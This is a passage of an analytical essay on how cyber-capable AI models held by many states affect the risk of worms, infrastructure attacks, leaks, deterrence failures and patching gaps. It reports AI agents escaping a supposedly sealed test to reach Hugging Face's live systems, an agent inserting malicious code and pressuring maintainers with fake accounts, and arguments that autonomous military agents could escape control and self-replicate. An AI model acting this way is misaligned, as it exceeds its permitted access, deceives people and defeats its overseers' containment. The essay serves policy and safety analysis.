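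GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro may both be such releases, although Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's exploit writing. There is no evidence that either can write an elite exploit. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox needed the victim to load a page, and it failed against Chrome. The closest published example from Mythos Preview took complete control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim, but far fewer than ten million machines run FreeBSD. No study has tested what ordinary hackers can do with three months and a model of this class. The survey's condition was a distant hypothetical when respondents considered it, but researchers could now test it.

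### Power, water, hospitals and shared suppliers

A power cut across a large region could cost more than any worm. In a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without electricity, at a cost of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. No hacker is known to have done anything like this to a working grid. When Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

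The record of attacks on water systems is even thinner. In 2021 an operator at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw a chemical setting jump to a dangerous level and immediately changed it back. Officials said it was a hacking attack, but the town's former manager later blamed an employee's mistake.

Attackers can stop an essential service without damaging machinery. Ransomware attacks halted Colonial Pipeline, the largest US pipeline system for refined oil products, and the meat processor JBS for several days each. Both stoppages caused long supply bottlenecks (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2021, *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions*). Hospitals are also exposed because they run on ordinary office computers. NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows machine in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every Windows machine in an American hospital network.

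An attack on a shared supplier can cause widespread harm without a worm. Change Healthcare handles payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. When criminals encrypted its systems in February 2024, pharmacies and doctors across the country spent weeks struggling to get paid, and the parent company, UnitedHealth, put its own costs at about $3 billion. The intruders had used a stolen password on a remote-access service that didn't require a second form of identification.

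That July the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. The crash was an accident, but an attacker who controlled such an update could reach as many machines at once. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The update affected more than twelve times as many computers as NotPetya but probably cost less, at least partly because the machines worked again once staff removed the bad file.

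Models help much less with wrecking generators than with an attack like the one on Change Healthcare, which mainly requires using stolen passwords and moving patiently through an office network. Cyber-capable models may therefore raise the risk of a billion-dollar supplier failure before they raise the risk of a $100 billion worm. Halstead and Righetti are probably right, though, that a worm's damage can grow further once someone has the exploit.

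### The sceptical case

Sceptics argue that cyberattacks have killed very few people and that victims have usually recovered, and so far both points are true. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of past worms that Halstead and Righetti use, chose the highest published cost wherever estimates differed, partly to show that even high estimates leave cyber risk smaller than many people claim. Researchers found no difference in death rates between English hospitals that WannaCry had infected and those it had not, though they called death rates a crude measure of harm to patients. One of the few deaths officially linked to a cyberattack occurred in London in 2024, when a blood-test result was delayed after a ransomware attack on the laboratory supplier. An NHS trust concluded that the delay had contributed to the patient's death.

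Victims have also recovered better than the headlines suggest. The Ukrainian government said half of the country's computers that NotPetya disabled were recoverable, and companies made some of their missed sales in the next quarter. Crosignani and colleagues found that cash reserves and bank credit helped firms through the disruption, although the attack had lasting effects on which companies traded with one another.

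This record is good evidence against expecting mass deaths from a worm, but weaker evidence that losses will stay near $10 billion, because luck limited the damage in 2017. If Hutchins had not noticed the web address, WannaCry would have gone on encrypting files at full speed. The company Kryptos Logic estimates that the kill switch prevented at least 14 million infections and reinfections. Maersk nearly lost all its data, and recovered partly because a local power cut had taken one backup server in Ghana offline when the worm arrived.

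Victims in 2017 could also get outside help, because most of the world was still working. Banks could lend to them, and there were enough replacement computers and technicians. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, 250,000 companies would need that help at the same time.

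## How much risk one more state adds

One state or one thief would be enough to release a worm that stopped 250,000 companies at once. Each new holder of a cyber-capable model therefore adds some risk, unless it is certain to do no harm. The added risk varies greatly with the kind of state.

### Adding up the holders

The formula that Halstead and Righetti use to combine five classes of attacker also works for individual states. Let p₁ be the chance that one holder causes a disaster within a year, p₂ the chance for another holder, and so on up to pₙ. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is one minus the chance that none does:

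P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The percentages that follow are invented examples.

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of letting its model's weights leak. With two holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With twenty holders it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

How much one more state adds to the risk of attack depends on which state it is, because states differ so much in their willingness to attack. If three reckless states each have an independent 2% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 5.9%. Adding seventeen cautious states with a 0.1% chance each raises the total only to 7.5%, while adding one more reckless state instead raises it to 7.8%.

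By the same formula, if the existing holders have a combined yearly chance R of causing a disaster, a newcomer with chance p raises it by p × (1 − R), because the newcomer makes a difference only in years when nobody else causes one. As long as R is small, the increase is almost exactly p, so it depends mainly on the new state and hardly at all on how many others already have a model. If the state could already have attacked without the model, only the amount by which the model raises its chance counts.

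Because small yearly chances add up, the three reckless states alone have about a 45% chance of causing at least one attack over ten years, and all twenty states together have about a 54% chance.

### What the lag does to leaks

A leak of model weights matters only until anyone can download an equally good model. Suppose each of the twenty holders gets one new model a year, as good as the best closed model on that day, and a free equivalent appears six months later. A theft in the second half of the year then gives the thief nothing new. Each holder's chance of a leak that matters falls from 2% to about 1%, and the chance of at least one such leak among the twenty falls from 33% to about 18%.

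Leaks from most national programmes would add no risk, because their models would be weaker than the public ones from the start. If only two of the twenty holders were ahead of the public models, the chance of a leak that added risk would be about 2%.

A holder that replaced its model every three months would always have a model worth stealing. The lag would then limit how long each leak mattered, but not how often leaks happened.

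The lag also doesn't protect against the theft of exploits, which stay useful until someone fixes the flaw. For exploits, a 2% chance may be too low. Since 2010 outsiders have published one large collection of a state's hacking tools, the NSA's, or about 6% a year for that agency. At 6% each, twenty holders would have a 71% chance each year of at least one such leak. That is surely too high, because it assumes that every cyber command has a collection like the NSA's and attracts as many thieves. The 6% is also based on a single case.

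### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the holders act independently, but a war or a diplomatic crisis can make several states dangerous at once. Suppose ten holders each have a 2% chance of attacking in an average year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is 18%. If instead each holder's chance is 15.5% in one crisis year out of ten and 0.5% in the other years, the average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls to about 12.5%. The attacks are concentrated in crisis years, which bring at least one attack four times out of five and often several, when governments are least able to help one another.

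One attack can also change the chance of the next, by inspiring imitators or prompting better security. Big worms seem to have prompted better security before, since Microsoft started its regular security updates in 2003 in response to a series of them, according to Halstead and Righetti.

A state with a good model can use it to break into other holders' networks, so each new holder may raise the chance of a leak for all the others. The formula leaves this out because it keeps each holder's chance fixed. Shared suppliers cause a similar problem. If ten cyber commands bought the same system for running their models, one flaw in it could expose all ten.

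### How willing states have been

North Korea and Russia seem to have been willing to release destructive software before they could spread it widely. Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry, which had no means of spreading, on 9 February 2017, two months before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploits. The leak seems to have given North Korea the ability to spread software it was already willing to release. Russia's hackers had started work on NotPetya in December 2016, but they may have obtained the exploits before the public did, so the order of events is less clear in their case.

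Russia's behavior since then suggests more restraint. According to Halstead and Righetti, it has not released another worm, even though it later waged a full-scale war against Ukraine. They suggest that Russia may fear a backlash from countries outside the war, and NotPetya also did considerable damage inside Russia. But Russia may instead have lacked suitable exploits, or preferred to save them for spying. An AI model that wrote plenty of good exploits would remove a shortage, but it would not reduce the fear of a backlash.

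North Korea earned very little from the WannaCry worm, but it took $81 million in a break-in at Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion in a 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. A government that hacks for income has little reason to go back to worms unless an AI model makes them much more profitable.

Most other states have strong reasons not to launch destructive cyberattacks. A worm is hard to control and may hit the attacker's own companies or those of its allies. Other governments largely tolerate spying but not destruction, so an agency with a good exploit can usually get more from it by stealing secrets. If a state does want to destroy something, bombs and missiles often work better. These reasons weaken in wartime and for governments already under heavy sanctions.

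Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate the yearly risk from this history. For the strongest states, they counted one destructive worm in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023, or about 4% a year. They also multiplied the yearly chance of a war between such states (0.4% to 4%, according to forecasting platforms) by a 20% to 50% chance that one of them would use a worm in that war, which gave 0.1% to 2% a year. For teams of about a hundred state-level hackers, their reasoning is almost entirely about North Korea.

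Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents thought states were more willing. The table applies their own capability figures to each group's median estimate of willingness. For each type of team, it shows the yearly chance of a data-destroying worm before help from better AI, and the chance if AI enabled every such team to build one.

| Source of the willingness estimate | State teams of 100: before → with AI | State teams of 1,000: before → with AI |
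|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 1.3% → 4% | 2.9% → 3% |
| Median superforecaster | 6% → 18% | 4.8% → 5% |
| Median expert | 19% → 57% | 33% → 35% |

AI adds almost nothing for the strongest states, because they can already build such worms. For the smaller teams, it triples the chance in every row, an increase of about 3 percentage points in one row and 38 in another. The rows differ only in how willing states are assumed to be, and testing a model can't measure that willingness.

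The experts' figure for the strongest states, a 33% chance per year, is hard to reconcile with the record. At that rate, a worm would have appeared in eight or nine of the 26 years, but only NotPetya did. Only four experts answered this question, so their median deserves little weight. The low figures also rest on thin evidence, because a history with one or two attacks fits a wide range of probabilities.

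Whichever row is right, the risk is probably very uneven within each group. If thirty states shared the 4% equally, each would have a chance of about 0.14%, close to the cautious states in the invented example. If North Korea accounts for most of it, the other 29 have much less. One more state like South Korea would then add very little risk through its own attacks, while one as isolated and short of money as North Korea might add several percentage points.

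### Deterrence when nobody is sure who attacked

Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify it and respond. Governments identified the states behind both worms of 2017, but slowly. The White House publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry after seven months, and the British and American governments blamed Russia for NotPetya after nearly eight. They followed up with sanctions and criminal charges. No government is known to have answered either worm with a comparable attack.

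This record is reassuring about escalation, because even an attack that caused $10 billion in damage did not lead victims outside Ukraine into a war. But it may also weaken deterrence, because a government considering another worm could conclude from 2017 that the punishment would be late and bearable.

Attackers can also plant false evidence. In February 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing forged clues that pointed to North Korea. Kaspersky's researchers spotted the forgery within weeks, but a government under pressure to respond within hours might not have waited for them.

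The spread of cyber-capable models is likely to make it harder to identify attackers. When only a handful of states could write an exploit as good as EternalBlue, a new one had few possible authors. If twenty states and several criminal groups can write one, its quality is much weaker evidence of who wrote it. Attackers who use the same free models and open-source software also leave similar traces. After the July 2026 attacks on Taiwan, the clearest published clue to the operator's origin was the language in the recovered files.

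Some states, however, care little about being identified, so better attribution would not restrain them much. Some cautious states hold back mainly because a worm might spread back to their own networks, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone knowing who released it.

### Parity or monopoly

Some people argue that the world would be safer if more than one state had such a model. Zhou Hongyi of the Chinese security company 360, for example, called for a Chinese deterrent, arguing that Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and had "democratised" cyberattacks. In its headline on Shen's article, the South China Morning Post called this "mutually assured disruption", a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

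The worry about a monopoly is reasonable, because a state that alone had a much better model could collect exploits against everyone else's systems without fearing retaliation in kind. It could also pressure other states without attacking them. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state controlling a hub in a global network has two powers, cutting others off and watching what passes through. The United States used the first power in June 2026. A country whose cyber defenders relied on a foreign model would also be exposed to the second, because their questions would reveal which of its systems had flaws.

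The nuclear record gives the argument some support. The only nuclear attacks took place while the United States was the only state with the bomb, although it did not use the bomb again in the remaining four years of its monopoly.

Suppose, as another invented example, that a sole holder has a 3% chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack. By the formula, adding a second holder lowers the total chance only if deterrence cuts each one's chance by more than about half, to below 1.5%. That may be realistic for two rivals that both depend heavily on computers. With twenty holders, each one's chance would have to fall below about 0.15%, a twentieth of the original figure, so an argument for a second holder doesn't carry over to a twentieth. Parity also doesn't prevent leaks, and a second holder roughly doubles that risk if its model is also ahead of the free ones.

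Exploits are also harder to use as a deterrent than warheads. A state can test a bomb in public and keep the rest of its arsenal, but demonstrating an exploit shows the victim which flaw to fix. A cyber-capable model partly solves this problem because a government could publish the model's scores on difficult tests. Rivals would then know that the government could find new exploits, but not which ones it already had.

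North Korea has most clearly shown itself willing to attack, but retaliation in kind would affect it least. It has few computers connected to the internet, so a rival's worm would do it limited damage. Halstead and Righetti suggest that it has more to fear from harming China, which provides aid and accounts for most of its trade. That pressure does not depend on any state having a comparable AI model.

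An American monopoly on a given level of ability now tends to last months. China's free models reached about the level of Mythos 5 within four to five months of its release, so China and any other state that downloads them already have roughly that ability. Matching the newest closed models would take a programme on the scale of the American ones. The remaining worry about monopoly is what Washington could do with its lead in those months.

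### Accidents

A cautious state can still cause a disaster by mistake. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between effects that attackers intend, effects they foresee but accept, and effects they don't foresee. North Korea apparently intended WannaCry to raise money and must have foreseen the disruption. Russia intended NotPetya to hurt Ukraine but did not foresee the harm to Russian companies. Much of the damage from NotPetya, which may be the costliest cyberattack ever, may therefore have been accidental.

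Models could make accidents more common by increasing the number of operations. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that one operation in 10,000 spreads disastrously out of control. A unit that runs ten operations a year has a 0.1% annual chance of such an accident. If AI agents allow the same unit to run 500, the chance rises to 4.9%. The state is no more aggressive than before, but it is now riskier than the reckless states in the earlier example. The real rate for spying is probably far lower, since most spies don't use software that spreads by itself. The calculation matters more for a state that often uses destructive tools.

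AI agents may also go beyond what their operators intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another company, during a test. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was sealed off. The models obtained login details and found a zero-day while getting out of it.

Woodward and Rogoyski see what happened as a failure of containment, which any organisation can learn to prevent on its own machines. They argue that the models did as they were told, finding complicated routes through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. They reject the description of the models as having gone rogue, which much of the press used, because it diverts attention from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

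This reading assigns responsibility correctly, but it is less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers and had strong reasons to keep its models inside the test. A new cyber command would have less experience, would deliberately remove the safeguards, and would connect its agents to real networks to reach its targets. Yu and colleagues' experiment and Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that even explicit limits may not be enough. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for users when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to state its limits explicitly.

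Woodward and Rogoyski add that regulators concentrate on how developers release models to the public, but the July failure happened inside a company before any release. A military unit's use of a model is even further from regulators' reach. OpenAI also told the public what had happened, and an intelligence agency probably would not.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into the wrong company does limited damage if its task is to look around. The danger is greater if its task is to destroy data, and greater still if it can decide for itself when to attack.

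### Autonomous military agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) of the Australian National University argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations with no human involved, and that a state could lose control of one.

They give two reasons why states would want such agents. Threatening a rival's electricity, water or fuel is a powerful means of coercion, so military designers would aim the agents at essential services. A state could also use an agent as a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This might appeal most to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Each state would also fear falling behind its rivals, so it might deploy an agent before testing it properly.

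Dubber and Lazar argue that a malfunction could become a catastrophe because a rogue program, unlike a rogue tank that runs out of fuel, could spread copies of itself around the world. It could also split a model into pieces that run on different machines and restore any piece that defenders remove, so defenders could never be certain they had found every piece.

Critics may say that AI agents are too fragile to work alone. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow fixed formats, and that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without any ability to adapt. To the objection that a model is too large to copy unnoticed, they reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time, and that a rogue agent could install its full model only on idle hardware and leave tiny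 programs elsewhere. They consider an international ban unworkable because states can't verify each other's cyber weapons without revealing the exploits, which would make the weapons useless.

Their claim about planning has held up. In 2025 they wrote that the weakest link was the final stage of an attack, where the agent has to decide for itself what to do inside the network. Two OpenAI models have since taken over the simulated network Zero Energy by themselves. That is still easier than choosing when to shut down a power company, but models are much closer to being able to do that than they were in 2025.

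The argument about copying is weaker. Even GLM-5.3 needs specialised chips, and most of the machines a worm can reach have none. A rogue copy would have to hide in data centres, whose owners pay for the chips and are likely to notice if someone else uses them. Splitting the model across ordinary computers would make it very slow. Dubber and Lazar concede that delays and limited bandwidth are obstacles but expect engineers to overcome them within a few years. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a network.

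A dead hand would be dangerous even if it never copied itself, because it would have to identify the attacker during a crisis, with damaged communications. A third country could plant false clues, as Russia did at the Olympics, and provoke retaliation against the wrong state. One more state with a cyber-capable model adds its own chance of attacking, and if it has a dead hand, it also adds the chance that someone else sets that system off.

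Dubber and Lazar also warn governments against giving such agents to proxies, hackers whom states use so that they can deny involvement. Proxies may be less careful than military units, and they give the state a way to escape blame, so using them weakens both restraint and deterrence.

### The US–China incident channel

An accident is more dangerous if the victim mistakes it for an attack. In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press article *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated it with Chinese officials shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

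The United States and China announced the agreement at the end of the visit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they will hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports the same in *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

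Berkowitz notes that the announcements leave unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Earlier communication lines between the United States and China often failed when they were needed. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence ministries' telephone line during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. That line requires 48 hours' notice for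 a call, which is too long for an attack that spreads as fast as WannaCry, which infected some 230,000 computers in seven hours.

Washington and Moscow had a better experience with their hotline, which they used dozens of times after the Cuban Missile Crisis. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes a US defence secretary who called it "invaluable in major crises". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are also fairly hopeful about China, pointing to a long-running agreement on military encounters at sea. They conclude that such arrangements last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical benefit.

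The AI channel would be most useful for an accident, such as an agent that strayed into a hospital network. But to use it, the state responsible would have to admit to running an operation, perhaps against the country it was calling. It might find it easier to report a stolen model or a faulty test.

The channel also connects only two holders, which may be among the least likely to release a worm in peacetime because both have so much to lose. It does not include North Korea or Russia, which released the worms of 2017. Twenty holders would form 190 pairs, and any pair might need to clear up a misunderstanding, but the agreement covers only one.

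## Whether defenders gain as much from the same models

The US–China channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Supporters of national models say the models can prevent attacks, because the ability to find flaws can be used to fix them as well as to exploit them.

### The argument that spread makes attacks harder

Suppose a country's cyber agency runs its model on the server program that the freight company uses. The model finds the missing length check, the agency tells the maker, and the maker releases a fix. Any exploit for that flaw then fails on every server with the fix installed, including those in countries that have no model, however good the attacker's model is. The calculations in the last section counted only the risk that a new holder adds, so they overstate the risk from holders that report the flaws they find.

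A national agency may also check software that nobody else would. NotPetya, for example, spread through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. An American company choosing critical software to protect could easily overlook M.E.Doc, but a Ukrainian agency would have good reason to check it first.

Supporters also want a model that no foreign government can switch off, as Washington did in June 2026. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* says that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that no list can anticipate who will be attacked next. A closed model may not help even approved users. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's defenders turned to a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked their requests. They then switched to an open Chinese model, which worked, according to CEPA's *Let's Not Tie Defenders'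 Hands*. Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims, though, and a hospital might not have managed the switch.

Saxe (2026) notes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, own more AI chips, and control the software, so they can check it before releasing it. Saxe also says that skilled teams can already break into any organisation they want, so AI adds less to what they can do. That applies to the strongest states but not to smaller teams, which have the most to gain from a model. Defenders' greater numbers help less than they might seem to, because defenders don't work as one team. A freight company may have one person looking after its servers, and chips in someone else's data centre don't help that person.

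These are good arguments for giving defenders access to strong models, but weaker ones for national programmes, which usually add little protection or danger beyond what the free models offer.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Rebecca Slayton, a political scientist and historian of technology at Cornell, argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the balance can be judged only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and that it depends on how much each side values its goal and what it has to spend. Slayton therefore rejects the common claim that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. The paper estimates that Stuxnet probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran, though both sides cared so much about the outcome that the expense may hardly have mattered to them. Slayton attributes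 much of attackers' success to badly managed defence, which suggests that the same AI model would help a well-run ministry much more than a neglected one.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) model land invasions and software flaws. In each model, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and in a year the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

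usable flaws = 10 × p × (1 − p)

When *p* is small, neither side finds many flaws. As *p* grows, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed, and the number of these usable flaws peaks when *p* is 50%. It then falls, and as *p* nears 100% the defender finds nearly everything, leaving the attacker little to use. If AI models push *p* towards 100%, software should eventually become safer than it was before them.

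That result assumes that every user installs every fix. Suppose instead that a typical user installs only 70% of them. The formula becomes 10 × p × (1 − 0.7p), and the numbers, all invented, look like this:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install 70% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 3.0 |

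The defender recovers almost completely if every patch is installed, but hardly at all if only 70% are, because the attacker can keep using flaws that the maker fixed long ago. Better models do little to prevent this. The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add with each version.

It also assumes that the two sides search independently. Before the current models, they apparently seldom found the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017), a study of more than 200 zero-day exploits by the research organisation RAND, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile in a year. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which would favour whichever side searched first.

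Who has access to a model matters as well as what the model can do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats these as separate questions, with access ranging from tightly controlled models to models available to everyone. Defenders who have exclusive access to a model for a while can get past the dangerous middle of the curve before attackers begin.

### Why fixes are slower than discoveries

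A model may find the missing length check in an hour. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the maker, whose programmers write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. The patch gap stays open until the freight company notices the release, tries it on a spare machine, chooses a night when the server can be offline, and installs it. If the server runs an old version that the maker no longer supports, there may be no fix to install.

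Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made the same point to *Fortune* in October 2026. He thinks AI has made it easier to find and exploit old flaws but has not sped up defence in the same way (Lake 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). Yang expects this to change if AI systems that run alongside a website can one day install urgent fixes without interrupting it. But CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed why companies test updates, and an AI system that installed fixes within minutes could spread a bad one just as fast.

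### Project Glasswing and the flood of flaws

The best record of what defenders can do with a head start comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026. Fasano and colleagues say the programme enabled these organisations to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI's similar effort, Daybreak, added to the money spent on searching for vulnerabilities.

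Epoch AI counted the security flaws rated "high" or "critical" that 21 notable organisations published. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May. Epoch AI expected it to keep rising because public records lag behind discoveries.

Partners' accounts are mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare also used Mythos Preview to work out which minor flaws an attacker could combine into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first. Amazon's cloud division found improvements to make in some of its best-tested software. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare sell security products and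 presumably like to be seen using the latest tools, but Mozilla has less reason to exaggerate.

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, and the project's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better at finding problems than the tools the project had used before. This is the result to expect at the right-hand end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, because an attacker using Mythos Preview on such a heavily checked program would also find little.

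AI-assisted discovery is only one cause of the rise in publicly recorded flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, now expects about 66,000 in 2026, or 181 a day, after the year's actual volume ran 46% above its February forecast. Other causes are a surge in notices on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and a company's work through a backlog of unregistered flaws. Some of the increase therefore comes from recording flaws rather than finding new ones. Even so, the people who have to read the notices can give each flaw less attention than before.

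None of these figures measures how many users installed the fixes. If a Glasswing partner found a flaw in April and fixed it in May, an attacker can still exploit it in December on any machine without the update.

### Who installs fixes last

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. Uren agrees with them that "the AI genie is out of the bottle", and thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. By November a model that good was free to download, although it needed dozens of specialised chips to run.

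The best measurement of how quickly fixes spread comes from October, when researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 42 million publicly reachable PHP services. Within six days their owners had updated more than 10 million, roughly a quarter, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. That is fast, given how many separate owners had to act, but about 32 million services still lacked the update. Experts said that millions of sites run versions of PHP that are probably too old to update.

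The owners slowest to fix security flaws tend to be small organisations without security staff and those with equipment that is expensive to replace. A hospital scanner or a waterworks controller may run the same software for decades. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline while they dealt with the PHP flaws, but a hospital can't take its scanner offline in the same way.

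Poorer states have more of these problems and less money to solve them. A government can download GLM-5.3 and use it to search the code of the national tax system, but it still needs engineers to repair the flaws it finds. It also depends on foreign software makers, which may have stopped supporting the versions it uses. ORF Middle East is probably right that open models are the most realistic option for such states. But these states would gain the ability to find flaws much sooner than the ability to fix them, which would put them in the worst part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

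### Black October

Security experts called the month "Black October" after a run of disclosures and break-ins. These events differed widely, and only some involved AI.

Several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a set of PHP flaws known together as PHP2Shell. The PHP developers had planned to release the fix before announcing the flaws, but the secret came out more than six hours early (Mowshowitz 2026, *The Hackening*). Dan Lorenc, whose company shipped repaired versions ahead of the agreed time, explained that a researcher had told his team that something was coming in PHP, and the team found the flaw independently that night. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, software makers will struggle to keep flaws secret for the days or weeks that a careful repair takes.

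Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. Nobody can be sure, because the flaws were about ten years old and a spy agency that had found them would have kept quiet. Attackers moved quickly once the news was out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes were released.

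Successful attacks took longer. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced break-ins and then withdrew the claims. Jones (2026) writes in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security industry came under scrutiny because its warnings had been slow to come true. The first good evidence dates from 24 October, when decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded intruders running commands on them. Constantin (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that the decoys used a setup that made the attack easier, so they don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

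On 26 October CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to deal with them. A CISA spokesperson told The Record that the list also covers failed attempts, so the listing did not confirm successful attacks, although headlines presented it that way.

The same day, Dream, the company that had analysed the attacks on Taiwan, claimed that hackers had combined PHP2Shell with other flaws to take full control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports targets in four countries and a link to China. Dream again had a commercial interest in the claim. If the account is right, the attack amounted to spying on a few dozen machines. In early December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking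 whether the industry had overreacted. It may have, but the updates and the closed websites reduced the number of targets, so the small number of known victims doesn't show that the danger was small.

Attackers also used AI directly. Ransomware affiliates had AI agents plan and carry out intrusions against an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving the steps, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). From late September to early October, a hacker used Artex, a tool US officials later linked to break-ins at several federal agencies. On 1 December, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, confirmed "some data compromise" on federal networks, which apparently involved AI tools, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026).

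Other stories that month were about AI models misbehaving with no hacker involved. AISI disclosed that during a test in July, an agent running Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project. The agent had also used fake accounts to press the project's maintainers to accept the code, but they refused. Another widely reported case turned out to be much less serious. Early reports said that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, but state officials said it had used a public website.

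For some of the largest incidents, the link to AI is weak or missing. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals on 29 October because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. A loss that size might cross California's threshold for a catastrophe, but hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from another exchange in 2025, before models could write difficult exploits. Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, blamed a hardware implant for stolen recovery phrases. Installing an implant requires access to the device, not an AI model. Hackers also attacked a grocery group and a medical testing company the same month. Such attacks happened every month before 2026, so their timing alone is not evidence that AI was involved.

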